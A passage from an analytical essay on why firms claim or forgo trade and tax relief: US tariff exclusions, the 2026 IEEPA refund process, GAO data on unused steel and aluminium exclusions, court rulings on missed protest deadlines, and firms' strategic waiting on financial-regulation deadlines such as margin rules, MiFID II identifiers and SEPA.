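Xie reports that filing through a representative, drawing a supportive comment, and lobbying were each associated with a 3.4% to 9.1% higher likelihood of approval, after controlling for other firm and product characteristics. If those are percentage points, as seems likely given the low overall approval rate, the smallest effect would raise a firm's chance from 12.9% to 16.3%. At a 25% tariff and one year of relief, spending an extra $10,000 for that improvement pays only if the firm imports at least about $1.2 million of the product. A firm just over the $310,000 threshold could therefore justify filing a request, but not spending another $10,000 on a lawyer to write it.

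Yan finds that USTR approved 22% of lobbied requests and 13% of all requests. Part of that gap comes from timing, because lobbied requests were more common on Lists 1 and 2, where USTR approved a much larger share of requests. If lobbied requests had matched the average for their lists, about 16% of them would have succeeded. On List 1 lobbying made almost no difference, with 33.1% of lobbied requests approved against 32.8% overall. On List 3 the figures were 14% and 5%, so lobbying seems to have mattered most where USTR rejected nearly all requests.

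It is less clear whether the help caused the approvals, because a firm with a strong case has more reason to pay for a lobbyist. Chor and his co-authors found that lobbying on trade was associated with success only after USTR had announced the tariffs, while lobbying on other subjects showed no such change. That rules out the simplest explanation, that well-connected companies win whatever they ask for, but the firms with the most to lose may still have both lobbied and had the best evidence.

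USTR's first reviewer spent 10 to 15 minutes on each request, and the second spent 7.5 to 15. These short reviews suggest that a professional could help by putting the information reviewers were looking for where they would see it. The paper's other results fit this explanation. Unsuccessful requests with professional features were less likely to fail for lack of information, and USTR took longer over requests with those features.

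### Refunds that required no argument

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president had exceeded his powers by imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). About 330,000 importers had paid close to $166 billion in these tariffs on some 53 million entries, according to American Action Forum's *The Shipment*. Unlike firms seeking exclusions, these importers did not have to show harm or prove that they could not buy elsewhere.

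CBP opened CAPE, an online system for the refunds, on 20 April. The importer of record, or the customs broker that filed the entries, uploads a list of up to 9,999 entry numbers and no other data. CBP removes the tariff, recalculates the duty and pays the difference with interest. *CBP Launches CAPE for IEEPA Duty Refunds* (2026), a running log by the customs broker GHY, describes the procedure.

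When success is nearly certain, a claim is worth making if the refund exceeds the cost of filing. An exclusion request that cost $10,000 and had a 12.9% chance of success needed about $77,500 in potential savings to break even. A refund claim that cost the same would need about $10,000, and a list of entry numbers should cost most firms far less than that to prepare.

Measured in money, take-up has been high.

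| Date (2026) | What CBP counted | Amount | Importers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Importers set up to receive electronic refunds | $120 billion owed to them | 26,664 |
| 14 April | The same | $127 billion owed to them | 56,497 |
| 29 June | Refunds sent to the Treasury for payment | $71 billion | No count |
| 11 September | Refunds sent to the Treasury for payment | $122 billion | No count |

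The March figures caused some alarm. Talking Points Memo's *Small Businesses Are Being Left Out of Tariff Refund Process* calculated that 8% of importers accounted for 72% of the money, an average of about $4.5 million each, while the rest were owed about $150,000 each. The 8% were the importers that had registered by that date, and CBP had not ranked them by size, so the largest 8% must account for at least 72%. The next 30,000 or so importers to register, between late March and mid-April, added only $7 billion, or about $235,000 each.

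Both counts measure importers that had set up electronic payment, not importers that had filed claims. EY (2026) makes this clear for the March count. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 56,497 importers had applied for refunds, but that number comes from a court filing dated six days before CAPE opened. Those importers, 17% of all importers, had given CBP their bank details in advance.

Later figures are much higher, with about $134.7 billion of refunds accepted for processing by 11 September. In October CBP opened CAPE to entries whose liquidation was final, if the importer had sued and the court had ordered CBP to recalculate the duty. Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase* covers roughly the first two weeks of that phase. Those nearly 16 million entries and the 27.2 million accepted by September add up to about 43 million of the 53 million.

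Those numbers cover entries and dollars, and CBP's progress reports have not counted firms, so nobody outside the agency can say what share of the 330,000 importers has claimed. Importers outside the April group probably have claimed, though the $134.7 billion total does not show this on its own, because it includes interest and is only about 6% more than the April group was owed. In September CAPE was still refusing entries with final liquidation, so the April group could not yet have claimed everything it was owed. But small importers add so little to the total that tens of thousands of them could be missing without noticeably changing it.

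Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reported in November that thousands of importers were still unpaid. Some had hit technical errors or had not submitted the right paperwork, and others had bought through a larger company that was the importer of record. By September, filers had submitted 286,044 lists to CAPE, and about 30% had failed the first automatic check. The main reasons were that the filer did not match the importer, an entry number was wrong or the spreadsheet did not fit the template. Firms can correct and resubmit a list, so the failure rate does not measure how many gave up.

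A further 20,184 refunds, worth about $1.3 billion, were stuck in September because the importer or its agent had not supplied bank details for an electronic payment. CBP had already approved these refunds, which averaged about $64,000. Supplying bank details takes too little effort to explain leaving that much unclaimed, so these firms had most likely overlooked a message or did not know that anything was missing. Some delays were CBP's fault. Members of Congress complained that CBP took so long to approve some importers' accounts that the 90-day limit on reopening a liquidation ran out first.

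Importers with entries whose liquidation is final again have to decide whether pursuing a refund is worth the cost. The government argues that it should refund duties on these entries only to importers that sued, and in August ABC News' *Government fights trade judge’s order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026) reported the government's challenge to a wider order. Diaz Trade Law advises importers to sue now, though it sells that service. Troutman Pepper Locke, another law firm, warned that a two-year limit on such suits would begin to expire as early as February 2027. Since then the trade court has certified a class action on behalf of more than 330,000 importers, and on 10 November the class's lawyers asked the judge to order refunds for all of them. The government has until 9 December to respond.

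An importer with a small claim can again rely on a class action instead of suing separately, and the class lawyers encourage this. Suppose a separate suit costs $10,000 and is certain to win, while the importer thinks the class action has an even chance of winning. Suing separately then raises the expected refund by half its full value, so it is worthwhile only for refunds above $20,000. For smaller refunds, waiting is reasonable, even if the class action later loses.

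### Tax refunds that companies leave behind

Zwick's study of corporate tax returns found that only 37% of eligible companies claimed refunds for their losses, and entitlement was not in doubt there either. Under the rules Zwick studied, a company that lost money could carry the loss back, setting it against earlier profits for an immediate refund of some past tax, or carry it forward and pay less tax on future profits.

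A company that does not claim the refund can still use the loss to reduce later tax, so it gives up less than the full refund if it returns to profit. Suppose the loss would produce a $30,000 refund today or save $30,000 of tax in three years. At a 7% discount rate, the later saving is worth about $24,500 now, so the company loses about $5,500 by waiting. If it never makes a profit again, it loses the whole $30,000, and a company that has just made a loss has some reason to worry about that.

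A gap of $5,500 might not cover the accountant's bill, so the low claim rate is not obviously unreasonable, although Zwick found that costs and benefits alone did not explain it. The sophisticated tax preparers in that study also had a different role from the representatives who filed exclusion requests. A representative could improve a request's chance of approval, whereas the merits were largely settled for a company entitled to a tax refund.

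### Relief without a request

The US government has also tried removing the need to apply. In December 2020 the Commerce Department created General Approved Exclusions from the steel and aluminium tariffs, which let any importer bring in 108 steel products and 15 aluminium products free of the tariff, with no form, quantity limit or expiry date. It chose products for which earlier requests had drawn no objections from American producers, so it would very likely have approved individual requests for them anyway.

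An importer of a listed product does not need a break-even calculation, because the relief cannot be refused and claiming it costs almost nothing. A firm that imports $20,000 a year gets the same relief per ton as one that imports $20 million, and no importer has to decide whether to wait for a competitor to file.

However, agencies have a reason to make firms ask for relief. In the model that Chor, Grant and Li use, the government does not know which goods within a category American buyers can only get from China, and it learns this from firms' requests. Commerce could write its list only because it had more than two years of requests and objections to draw on. It still got some of the list wrong, and about a year later, after public comments, it removed about a quarter of the products. The scheme ended in March 2025, when President Trump abolished exclusions from the metal tariffs.

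While a General Approved Exclusion was in effect, an importer still had to know that its product was on the list and put the right code on its customs entry to avoid the tariff.

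## Why tariff relief already granted goes unused

An importer that won its own exclusion from the steel and aluminium tariffs still had to claim it by putting the exclusion's number on the customs entry for each shipment. In its 2023 audit, GAO found that importers had never claimed most of the exclusions Commerce had approved. Firms seem to have requested most of this unused relief without expecting to need all of it, though some may have forgotten about their exclusions after getting them. Other importers needed their exclusions but lost the money because a customs deadline passed while they waited for another agency to decide a request or correct a mistake.

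### What GAO counted

GAO compared the roughly 207,000 exclusions that Commerce approved from March 2018 to September 2021 with CBP records of the customs entries on which importers had claimed an exclusion by November 2021. It also compared them with Census Bureau statistics on how much of each product the country imported from 2013 to 2017, before the tariffs. GAO counted an exclusion as used if an importer had claimed it even once.

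| | Steel | Aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions approved | about 188,000 | about 20,000 |
| Exclusions never used | 71% | 62% |
| Share of the approved quantity that importers brought in | 9% | 11% |
| Average share of the quantity used, among exclusions used at all | 36% | 37% |
| Exclusions with at least one near-duplicate | 85% | 80% |

The unused shares of 71% for steel and 62% for aluminium are somewhat too high, because exclusions generally lasted a year from approval and many were still valid when GAO's data ended. But 60% of the unused steel exclusions and 75% of the unused aluminium ones had already expired. Even if importers later used every exclusion that was still valid, over 40% of all steel exclusions and over 45% of aluminium ones would have gone unused, apart from any late claims for earlier shipments.

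The exclusions that importers did use were worth having. They saved about $2.6 billion in tariffs, or roughly $43,000 each.

### Asking for more than they needed

Importers that claimed their steel exclusions brought in only 36% of the approved quantity on average, so they had asked for nearly three times what they bought. Forgetting does not explain this gap, because a firm that forgot about its exclusion would have used none of it.

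The near-duplicate exclusions suggest the same thing. GAO grouped exclusions into a cluster when Commerce had approved them on the same day for the same importer, product code and countries of origin. Steel clusters averaged about seven exclusions, and one contained 948. But GAO did not compare dimensions or alloys, which each request specified, so many of the 948 were probably the same kind of product in different sizes.

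Filing for every size can make sense. Suppose a firm buys steel bar in seven sizes and will order $100,000 worth of each of two sizes next year, but does not yet know which two. Commerce may take months to decide, so the firm files before the orders come in. If Commerce approves 80% of such requests, each one has an expected value of about $5,700 (0.8 × 2/7 × $25,000 in tariffs). Most of the work after the first request is copying, so the firm should file all seven. If Commerce approves them all, the firm uses two and leaves 71% unused. The match with GAO's figure for steel is a coincidence, but the example shows that a large share of exclusions can go unused without anyone being careless.

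Commerce also approved far more metal than importers had been bringing in. More than 80% of the exclusions were in product categories where approvals exceeded the highest import level of the five years before the tariffs. In the most extreme cases, three categories of steel tube and pipe, Commerce approved an average of 440,000 tonnes a month, about a quarter of all the steel tonnage it approved. Imports in each category's highest earlier year came to about 5,000 tonnes a month combined. At that pace, importers would have used about 1% of the approved tonnage even if they had claimed an exclusion on every tonne. Those categories explain only part of the shortfall, because importers used at most about 12% of the tonnage approved for everything else.

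Industry representatives gave GAO several reasons for requesting more than firms needed. Firms did not know whether or when Commerce would approve a request, so they asked for all they could. Some wanted a reserve in case a supplier failed. Firms may also have requested large quantities as a tactic, because a domestic producer that objected was supposed to show that it could meet the need within eight weeks, which is harder for 10,000 tonnes than for 100. Importers had reason to worry about refusals, and some are still contesting them. In August, the Court of International Trade (2026) sent Commerce's denials of requests by Mirror Metals, a steel importer, back to the department.

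The rules on who could use an exclusion probably added to the surplus of unused ones. A Section 301 exclusion covered every importer of a product, but a metal exclusion normally covered only the firm that requested it. If three distributors bid to supply the same factory, each needed its own exclusion, and at most one would use it. Commerce later said it wanted to discourage requests based on purchase inquiries, so some distributors were probably filing before they had won a sale.

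A small group of exclusions served as a reserve. South Korea, Brazil and Argentina had accepted quotas on some metals in place of tariffs, and about 10,000 exclusions let importers exceed these quotas. CBP officials told GAO that many importers saved these exclusions until the quota ran out. In 2020 steel imports from Argentina reached only about 15% of the quota, so few importers of Argentine steel would have needed an exclusion that year.

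Some firms may have tried to claim an exclusion and failed. CBP's system rejected an entry if the importer, product code, country, dates or exclusion number did not match its records, and CBP staff copied and pasted Commerce's data until November 2021. GAO found that the two agencies' records differed on almost 10,000 exclusions, about 5%. The rate was 9% for exclusions requested through the old comment website and 3% for those requested through the portal. Even if every mismatch had blocked an importer, they would account for no more than 7% of the unused exclusions. The true share is surely lower, because the agencies fixed some errors by email without updating the lists that GAO compared, and other errors favoured the importer. In about 60% of the quantity mismatches, CBP had recorded a larger allowance than Commerce approved.

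Some importers may still have forgotten to use their exclusions. GAO did not report how often importers paid the tariff on shipments for which they held a valid exclusion, the figure that would come closest to settling the question. But on 3,884 exclusions, about 6% of those used, importers claimed more than Commerce had approved, which CBP's system did not prevent because it did not track quantities. For forgetting to be the main cause of unused exclusions, firms would have had to forget mostly the surplus ones that they had little use for.

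### Making firms certify their need

Requesting more relief than it needed took a firm little effort but burdened others. Commerce had a fixed number of reviewers, so unneeded requests left them less time for the others. Domestic producers had to read every request or risk missing one they would have opposed. The resulting delays gave firms another reason to ask early and to ask for more.

In December 2020 the Commerce Department tried to stop firms from requesting more tariff relief than they would use. Its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariff Exclusions Process* (2020) required an official of each requesting firm to certify that the firm expected to use the full quantity in all its active exclusions and pending requests within the next calendar year. The official also had to certify that the firm was not seeking the exclusion solely to hedge or arbitrage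 the price. A firm that wanted another exclusion for the same product had to certify that it had imported the full amount last time, or had meant to but could not for a reason such as a lost contract. The form included a reminder that false statements to the government are unlawful.

Because the certificate counted pending requests, it banned firms from requesting more than they needed as a hedge against refusal. Before the rule, a firm that needed 1,000 tonnes and expected Commerce to refuse half of what it asked for could request 2,000 tonnes and expect to get about 1,000. After the rule, it could honestly request only 1,000 and expect to get 500. The rule did not reduce the uncertainty that had led firms to over-ask, so a firm that obeyed it took on more risk.

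At first the rule changed little. The share of steel exclusions that importers used within 150 days of approval rose from 21% before the rule to 23% after it. For aluminium, the share rose from 31% to 33%. Commerce's preliminary calculation also showed only a marginal effect.

GAO's comparison may understate the improvement. Importers could claim an exclusion on earlier shipments for many months, and those with newer exclusions had had less time to do so. The mix of requests also changed because the same rule created General Approved Exclusions (Akin Gump, *Commerce Introduces General Approved Exclusions (GAEs) and Other Changes*, 2021), so many firms no longer had to request exclusions for those products. If firms had used exclusions for those products more than others, removing them would have lowered the rate and hidden some of the rule's effect.

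Checking documents may have worked better than asking for signatures. In early 2022 Commerce began asking firms that made large requests to send proof within 30 days. Resellers had to produce purchase orders for the exact product, and Commerce did not accept quotations or orders more than a year old. The steel tonnage Commerce approved each month had not fallen in 2021, but it fell in the first three months of 2022, and use of exclusions rose in the first half of that year. But in January 2022 the United States also replaced the tariffs on many European products with tariff-rate quotas, which let in a set quantity at a lower rate, so some importers no longer needed exclusions. GAO could not separate the effects of the two changes.

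In August 2023 Commerce proposed further certification and documentation requirements, according to International Trade Today's *BIS Proposes Changes to Section 232 Exclusion Process* (2023). Commerce also proposed "general denied exclusions", a list of products for which it had consistently refused requests after objections. This was arguably the more promising idea, since a firm has no reason to file a request as a hedge if it already knows the answer. In January 2024 Commerce told GAO that it would study whether its reviews had changed what firms asked for. But the government ended the request process in February 2025, and GAO closed its recommendation as no longer valid.

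### Refund deadlines that ran during the wait

Importers of Chinese goods could also lose relief if USTR granted an exclusion after the time to claim a refund had run out. USTR backdated its exclusions to the day each tariff began, but an importer had to ask CBP for the refund before the duty became final. After liquidation, that meant filing a protest within 180 days. In the cases below, CBP liquidated entries about 330 days after the importer filed them, so an importer that took no earlier step had about 510 days from entry to claim. USTR had no deadline for deciding requests, so it could grant an exclusion later than that, for example on day 546.

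Two importers sued over this. ARP Materials imported a synthetic rubber powder on List 2, and Harrison Steel Castings imported vehicle fittings on List 3. In both cases USTR granted an exclusion that other importers had requested. The trade court's ruling, *ARP Materials, Inc. v. United States* (Baker, 2021), sets out the dates of each shipment.

| Importer | Entered | Liquidated | Last day to protest | Protest filed | Result |
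|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARP | 30 Aug 2018 | 26 Jul 2019 | 22 Jan 2020 | None | No refund |
| ARP | 21 and 24 Sep 2018 | 16 Aug 2019 | 12 Feb 2020 | 2 Mar 2020 | Too late |
| ARP | 27 Sep 2018 | 23 Aug 2019 | 19 Feb 2020 | None | No refund |
| ARP | 17 Jul 2019 | 12 Jun 2020 | 9 Dec 2020 | 27 Jun 2020 | Refunded |
| Harrison | 27 Sep 2018 | 23 Aug 2019 | 19 Feb 2020 | 31 Mar 2020 | Too late |
| Harrison | 12 Oct 2018 | 6 Sep 2019 | 4 Mar 2020 | 31 Mar 2020 | Too late |

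USTR published ARP's tariff exclusion on 31 July 2019, which left ARP at least 175 days to protest each of its first four entries. A single protest filed between 23 August 2019 and 22 January 2020 would have covered all four. ARP filed its first protest on 2 March 2020, 199 days after CBP had liquidated the two entries it named and 19 days past the 180-day deadline.

Harrison reacted much faster, protesting five days after USTR published the exclusion for its fittings on 26 March 2020. The protest was still 41 days late for one entry and 27 days late for another. CBP refunded the duty on two other entries in the same protest because their 180-day protest periods had not ended.

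Harrison could have saved its claim only by acting before it knew whether USTR would grant the exclusion. In May 2019, CBP had published instructions for importers of products covered by a pending exclusion request. An importer could ask CBP to postpone liquidation, then correct the entry if USTR granted the exclusion. Or it could file a protective protest based on the pending request, and CBP would hold the protest until USTR decided.

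The importers, ARP and Harrison, argued that they had not needed to protest. An importer normally reaches the trade court by protesting to CBP and then suing if CBP denies the protest. A separate provision lets the court hear other tariff disputes, but only if the normal route was unavailable or plainly inadequate. ARP and Harrison said the normal route was unavailable because USTR had made the decision that mattered and CBP had only collected the money.

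In *ARP Materials, Inc. v. United States* (Hughes, 2022), the Federal Circuit rejected the importers' argument that they could sue without a timely protest. Customs and Border Protection had decided what the goods were and which tariff code described them, and importers can protest that kind of decision. This was true even though the classification became wrong only later, when the US Trade Representative backdated the exclusion. The court also held that the importers' delay in protesting did not make the protest route inadequate. The courts decided they had no power to hear the claims, so they never ruled on whether the importers deserved the money.

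### Whether Harrison could have known

Baker wrote that the importers had "regrettably dropped the ball". For ARP this is hard to dispute. Harrison's case is closer.

Several points count against Harrison. The other importer filed its request on 12 August 2019, before CBP liquidated either shipment, and anyone could read it on USTR's website. CBP's instructions were also public. Harrison did not need to predict what USTR would do in order to file a protective protest, and it plainly knew how to file a protest. Governments also need a date after which a tax bill is settled, and there would be no such date if every importer that learned of an exclusion late got an exception.

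In Harrison's favour, finding that request meant searching up to 30,000 List 3 requests for one that described its product. USTR approved about one List 3 request in twenty, and the tariff on Harrison's shipments was 10%, so a protective protest on $100,000 of fittings had an expected value of about $500. A firm could reasonably have decided that this was not worth a broker's time, although one protest can cover many shipments, which lowers the cost of protecting each one.

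USTR caused some of the delay. It took 222 days (more than seven months) to grant the request, while its List 3 decisions averaged nearly five months. At the average pace, the notice would have appeared around mid-January, about five weeks before Harrison's first deadline, and a firm that protested within five days would have met that deadline.

The judges also differed on what Harrison should have done. Baker pointed to a protective protest, which Harrison could have filed within 180 days after each liquidation. Hughes pointed to an extension, but the first shipment was liquidated only 11 days after the other importer's request, so an extension was nearly useless there unless Harrison had filed its own request earlier.

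Harrison could have protected itself, and the law is clear about who bears the loss. But a firm that waited for USTR's answer could not have recovered the duty on shipments from the first five or six weeks of the tariff, however quickly it then acted. Although the relief was backdated, by 26 March 2020 the firm could protest only shipments that had entered since about the start of November 2018. The trade court treated the two suits as test cases, which suggests that other importers had similar claims.

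### Approvals with mistakes in them

An importer could also win an exclusion in time but have the government record it incorrectly. SXP Schulz Xtruded Products, which imported steel bars for making pipe, first asked Commerce for a metal tariff exclusion on 26 April 2019. Commerce denied that request but granted a second one in October. The exclusion should have applied from the April date, before all five of SXP's shipments, but Commerce dated it from the second request, on 4 September, after all five.

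SXP asked for a correction. In May 2020 Commerce fixed the date but swapped the countries of the German and Austrian suppliers. In July it fixed the countries but brought back the wrong date. It did not issue a fully correct approval until 11 May 2022, a week after SXP sued.

CBP liquidated the five shipments, and SXP's broker protested all of them on 4 November 2020. That was 222 days after liquidation for two of them, 208 and 201 days for the next two, and exactly 180 days for the last. SXP recovered the duty only on the last one. Someone appears to have tracked a single deadline for the whole batch, though that is not in the court record.

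SXP argued that protesting earlier would have been pointless because its approval did not cover the shipments. In *SXP Schulz Xtruded Products LLC v. United States*, Choe-Groves (2023) rejected this argument and dismissed the claim for the four shipments that SXP had not protested on time. The approval had the same error when SXP filed its one timely protest, which eventually led to a refund. SXP could have protested the others on time or asked for more time, and CBP had published guidance on both options more than four months before the first deadline. SXP had been trying to recover $343,193.50.

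In another case, the company requesting the exclusion made the first mistake. Bilstein, a steel processor, asked Commerce in July 2018 to exclude steel that VoestAlpine would import for it. The request named the wrong importer and gave a product code whose last four digits were invalid. Commerce approved the request that September, although its rules called for CBP to check the code first. VoestAlpine could not match the exclusion to its shipments in November 2018 and paid the tariff.

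The two companies said they noticed the problem in September 2019, a month before CBP liquidated the shipments. They did not protest or ask for an extension. In January 2021 Commerce issued a corrected exclusion backdated to July 2018, but by then the duty had been final for nine months. Barnett (2021), in *VoestAlpine USA Corp. v. United States*, found a "clear lack of diligence" and dismissed the suit as moot because Commerce had already granted the only relief the court could order from it. Barnett (2022), in *VoestAlpine USA Corp. v. United States*, withdrew that ruling but dismissed the suit for failing to state a valid claim, along with a second suit involving the same invalid code.

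The table below takes one lost shipment from each case and counts in days from its entry.

| Importer | Correct exclusion issued | Last day to protest | Protest filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP | 313 | 509 | 528 |
| Harrison | 546 | 510 | 551 |
| VoestAlpine | 790 | 515 | Never |
| SXP | 1,107 | 512 | 554 |

Only ARP had a correct exclusion before its deadline to protest passed. The others needed to protest based on an exclusion that had not yet been granted or corrected.

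In 2020 it was unclear whether such a protest would work. In the 2021 ruling, Barnett reasoned that CBP has no power to correct Commerce's mistakes, so a protest could give the importer more time but might not allow it to sue if CBP denied the protest. *Errors in 232 Exclusion Can Be Hard to Fix*, a post on a customs-law blog, pointed out this risk. Choe-Groves later took the firmer view that SXP could have protested and then sued. Under either view, it made sense for an importer to protest, because a protest cost little and kept the duty from becoming final.

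Outcomes also depended on what kind of mistake Commerce made and whether the government contested the case. Transpacific Steel held three exclusions with wrong product codes, much like Bilstein's, and the government settled and paid refunds, according to Trade Law Daily's *US Agrees to Drop Section 232 Duties, Pay Refunds* (2022). In *AM/NS Calvert LLC v. United States*, importers challenged Commerce's refusal of their exclusion requests. The court let Commerce reconsider on condition that Commerce have CBP apply any exclusions it then granted to every entry whose liquidation was not final when Commerce first refused.

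Commerce approved Bilstein's faulty request before voestAlpine's steel arrived. If Commerce had refused the request, as its rules required, Bilstein could have resubmitted it with the original date. Barnett noted that this might not have been enough, because the first six digits of the code were valid but wrong for this steel, and Bilstein might have corrected only the last four. But Bilstein would at least have known that something was wrong before the steel arrived.

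## Waiting for a deadline to move in financial reform

Harrison and SXP lost refunds while they waited for an agency to act. But firms facing new financial rules have often gained by waiting, because governments have postponed many of the deadlines and sometimes dropped a rule altogether. A firm that expects this may delay its preparations on purpose, and just before the deadline it looks the same as a firm that has never heard of the rule.

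### When waiting is the cheaper bet

Suppose it costs a firm K to prepare for a rule in good time. If it leaves the work to the last moment, it pays a fraction r more for rushing, plus a cost F for finishing late, such as a fine or lost business. If the government repeals the rule first, which the firm thinks will happen with probability p, a firm that waited pays nothing. Waiting is cheaper on average when

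(1 − p) × (K(1 + r) + F) < K.

With K = 100, r = 0.3 and F = 20, a firm that prepares early pays 100 whether or not the rule survives. A firm that waits pays 150 if the rule survives and nothing if it is repealed, so the two choices cost the same on average when p, the chance of repeal, is 1/3. If that chance is 40%, waiting costs 90 on average, 10 less than preparing early.

Governments sometimes drop rules, as US exporters of AI chips saw in 2025, but they postpone them more often. Postponing a rule saves a firm much less than dropping it, because the firm still has to do the work and gains only the use of its money in the meantime. The table uses the same costs and a 7% interest rate.

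| What the firm hopes for | What it pays if that happens, in today's money | Chance needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | 0 | 33% |
| A one-year postponement that also cuts the cost of the work to 80 | 75 | 66% |
| A one-year postponement | 93 | 88% |
| A six-month postponement | 97 | 94% |

If rushing and lateness together would add 50 to a firm's bill, waiting makes sense only when a six-month postponement is 94% likely, and few deadlines are that likely to move. If they would add only 5, a 60% chance is enough.

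A regulator can also keep the deadline and promise not to penalize anyone for a while, which removes only the penalty, F. A firm that waited would still pay 130 to comply in a rush, so the promise gives it no reason to wait unless rushing costs nothing extra.

### Rules that came later than the law

Waiting is also more appealing when nobody yet knows what a rule will require. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which overhauled US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, required agencies to write several hundred rules, many of them within a year. The agencies missed many of those deadlines.

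The act's Volcker rule stops banks from trading for their own profit and from owning most hedge funds. The ban took effect in July 2012, but the five agencies responsible did not adopt the detailed rule until December 2013. The Federal Reserve had given banks until July 2014 to conform, and it extended that deadline by a year when the agencies adopted the rule. In 2011, a bank had to guess where the agencies would draw the line between trading for itself and holding shares to sell to customers.

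Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan still began closing trading desks early, in 2010, probably because those desks' work was clearly banned however the agencies worded the rule. Banks had much less reason to hurry with activities that the final rule might allow.

Late guidance raises the expected cost of preparing early, because a firm may have to redo some of the work. Suppose there is an even chance that the final rule will force it to redo 40% of the job. Preparing early then costs 120 on average instead of 100, and the chance of repeal needed to justify waiting falls from 33% to 20%.

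Non-American banks faced a similar problem with swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange future payments. Large swap dealers had to start registering with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, at the end of 2012. The CFTC had not yet settled which of its rules would apply to foreign dealers' trades outside the US. It gave foreign dealers temporary relief that December and published its guidance the following July. A London bank that rebuilt its systems in 2012 to meet every rule might have done some unnecessary work.

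### Margin rules and the firms they spared

Dodd-Frank also told US regulators to write margin rules, which require collateral on uncleared derivatives. The regulators finished them in late 2015, more than four years after Congress wanted them. By then they were following an international standard from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, and IOSCO, its counterpart for securities regulators.

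The standard phased in its initial margin rules by firm size, starting with the largest. Initial margin is collateral that each side sets aside in case the other defaults. Regulators delayed the whole schedule by nine months before it began, and dealers with more than €3 trillion of uncleared derivatives started in September 2016. The threshold fell each September, reaching €750 billion in 2019, and was originally due to fall to €8 billion in September 2020. That last step would have brought in many asset managers, insurers and pension funds at once.

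In July 2019 the Basel Committee and IOSCO split the last step in two, according to JD Supra. Firms above €50 billion would start in September 2020, and those above €8 billion a year later. In April 2020 the committees postponed both dates by a year because the pandemic had displaced staff and firms were busy managing volatile markets (Basel Committee, 2020). The new dates were 1 September 2021 and 1 September 2022, according to *BCBS and IOSCO announce a one-year deferral*, a notice from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. Neither date was postponed again.

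No regulator seems to have published regular figures on how many firms were ready, so it is hard to say how many were waiting for a postponement. But even a fund that started early could be held up by a bottleneck. Each pair of firms had to negotiate a collateral agreement, agree how to calculate the margin and open accounts with a custodian bank, and the same few dealers and custodians were on the other side of nearly every negotiation.

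Many of these firms turned out to have little to do. Two parties exchange initial margin only when the amount between them exceeds €50 million, or $50 million under the US rules. A fund might have €8.5 billion of interest-rate swaps lasting two to five years, split evenly among five dealers. The regulators' standard schedule sets margin on such swaps at 2% of their face value, or €34 million with each dealer. The rules cover this fund, but it posts no initial margin because each amount is below €50 million. Currency forwards that end in delivery of the currency count toward the €8 billion that brings a firm under the rules, but they require no initial margin. The rules may therefore cover a pension fund that uses these forwards to hedge its foreign shares, even if it never comes near the €50 million threshold.

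In March 2019 the committees confirmed that their standard did not require paperwork or custody accounts between parties below the threshold. For a fund like this one, this had practically the same effect as repeal. A fund that had spent 2018 negotiating with five dealers had wasted much of the effort and would have lost nothing by waiting.

A fund did not have to gamble on the deadline moving. It could calculate its margin with each dealer early, which costs far less than negotiating the accounts. It could then leave the contracts until later and prepare only where it was close to the threshold. This was the sensible course, but a regulator counting signed contracts would have found that fund as unprepared as one that had done nothing.

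### Trading clients without an identifier

MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial markets, requires investment firms to report their trades to regulators. For each client that is a company or a fund, the report must include a legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that the client gets from an issuing organization and renews each year. The EU postponed MiFID II by a year, to 3 January 2018, largely because regulators' data systems were not ready.

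On 20 December 2017, two weeks before that date, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) announced six months of relief. ESMA and the national regulators had learned only in the preceding weeks that some investment firms would not have codes from all their clients in time. Under the relief, a firm could keep serving a client without a code if the client first gave it the documents it needed to apply for one, according to ICMA's *ESMA statement to support the smooth introduction of the LEI requirements* (2017), a briefing from a bond-market trade body. Britain's FCA had to change a check in its reporting system to make the relief work.

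The waiting formula explains little here, because a code costs roughly €100 a year or less and companies had almost nothing to save by waiting for a postponement. The likelier cause is that investment firms had the duty to report, but their clients had to get the codes. A company that bought bonds twice a year had no reason to think about codes until it next wanted to trade. Trading venues had a harder problem, because they needed codes from companies outside the EU whose securities traded on European markets. Some venues told regulators that they needed more time just to inform those companies of the rules.

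The relief gave clients little reason to delay further, because they had to produce their documents before they could trade. In June 2018 ESMA's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) confirmed that the relief would end on 2 July as scheduled, because many more clients and issuers now had codes. ESMA gave no percentages, so outsiders could not check how much coverage had improved.

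### The euro payments deadline

The best readiness data come from the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), which replaced national formats for bank transfers and direct debits in euros with common ones. Banks launched the common formats in 2008 and 2009, but their use was voluntary and few customers switched. In late 2011 Germany sent under 6% of its credit transfers in the new format and the Netherlands under 1%. The old formats still worked, and a company gained little by switching before its bank and its customers did. In March 2012 the EU therefore made the switch compulsory by 1 February 2014.

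The table combines European Central Bank (ECB) figures on the share of payments in the new format with figures from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 248/2014* (2014) and SEPA for Corporates' *ECB SEPA Statistics* (2014).

| Month | Credit transfers | Direct debits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | 40% | – |
| September 2013 | 56% | 7% |
| November 2013 | 64% | 26% |
| December 2013 | 74% | 41% |
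| February 2014 | 94% | 80% |

The ECB's *Second SEPA Migration Report* (October 2013) warned that there was "no alternative" to meeting the deadline of 1 February 2014. It also reported that many companies planned to switch only in the last quarter of 2013 or later. On 9 January 2014, 23 days before the deadline, the European Commission proposed letting banks accept the old formats for six more months. The ECB's *Statement of the Eurosystem on SEPA Migration End Date* (2014), issued the same day, said that the February deadline still applied.

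Many analysts had predicted a delay, according to Treasury & Risk's *6 month transition period for SEPA* (2014), and an analyst at the research firm Celent called it inevitable in FinTech Futures' *Pass Go, Do Not Go to Jail*. In The Irish Times' *Will deadline move again?*, a feature paid for by advertisers, the head of payments at the Irish bank AIB said he was not surprised.

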